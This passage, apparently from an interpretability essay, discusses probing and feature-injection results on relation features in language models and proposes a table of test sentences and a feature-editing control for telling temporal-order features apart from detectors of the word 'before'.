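Here wᵢ is the probe's weight on feature i. Features with large weights tend to move the score more than random ones, whether they represent a relation or a word that often accompanies it. The weak results on the smaller models show that a large shift isn't guaranteed. Diera and Scherp limit their claim to the probe and did not test whether the edits changed the words the model predicts.

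They also tried an unfamiliar sentence, "A occurs with B", on Llama. The probe's accuracy, averaged over layers and relations, fell from 72% to 47%, and the effect of injection fell from 72% to 48%. These averages suggest that the signals depend considerably on wording, though the paper describes them as mostly independent of the prompt and emphasises that accuracy at the best layer stayed high.

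### Adapting these tests to event order

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Diera and Scherp tested causal or temporal relations, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how many order features would only detect words. Their tests can still be applied to these relations. For "before", a researcher can inject the word in a non-temporal sense, and can write a paraphrase that gives the order without the word.

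| Text | Detects the word "before" | Detects "before" only in its temporal sense | Marks that the alarm rang first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The witness stood before the judge. | active | silent | silent |
| The lights failed before the alarm rang. | active | active | silent |
| The alarm rang before the lights failed. | active | active | active |
| The alarm rang at noon and the lights failed at one. | silent | silent | active |

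The first sentence alone would not be enough to detect a feature for the temporal sense of "before", which is still a feature for one connective. The last sentence is enough to detect it, but its clock times add another cue, so it needs a version with the two times swapped.

The test also needs a harder control alongside Diera and Scherp's random one. A researcher can edit the 20 features with the largest relation contrasts and, separately, another 20 with the largest connective contrasts, using natural values for both sets. If the first set represents event order, only editing the second should change the answer when "The lights failed after the alarm rang" is the donor for sentence 1.
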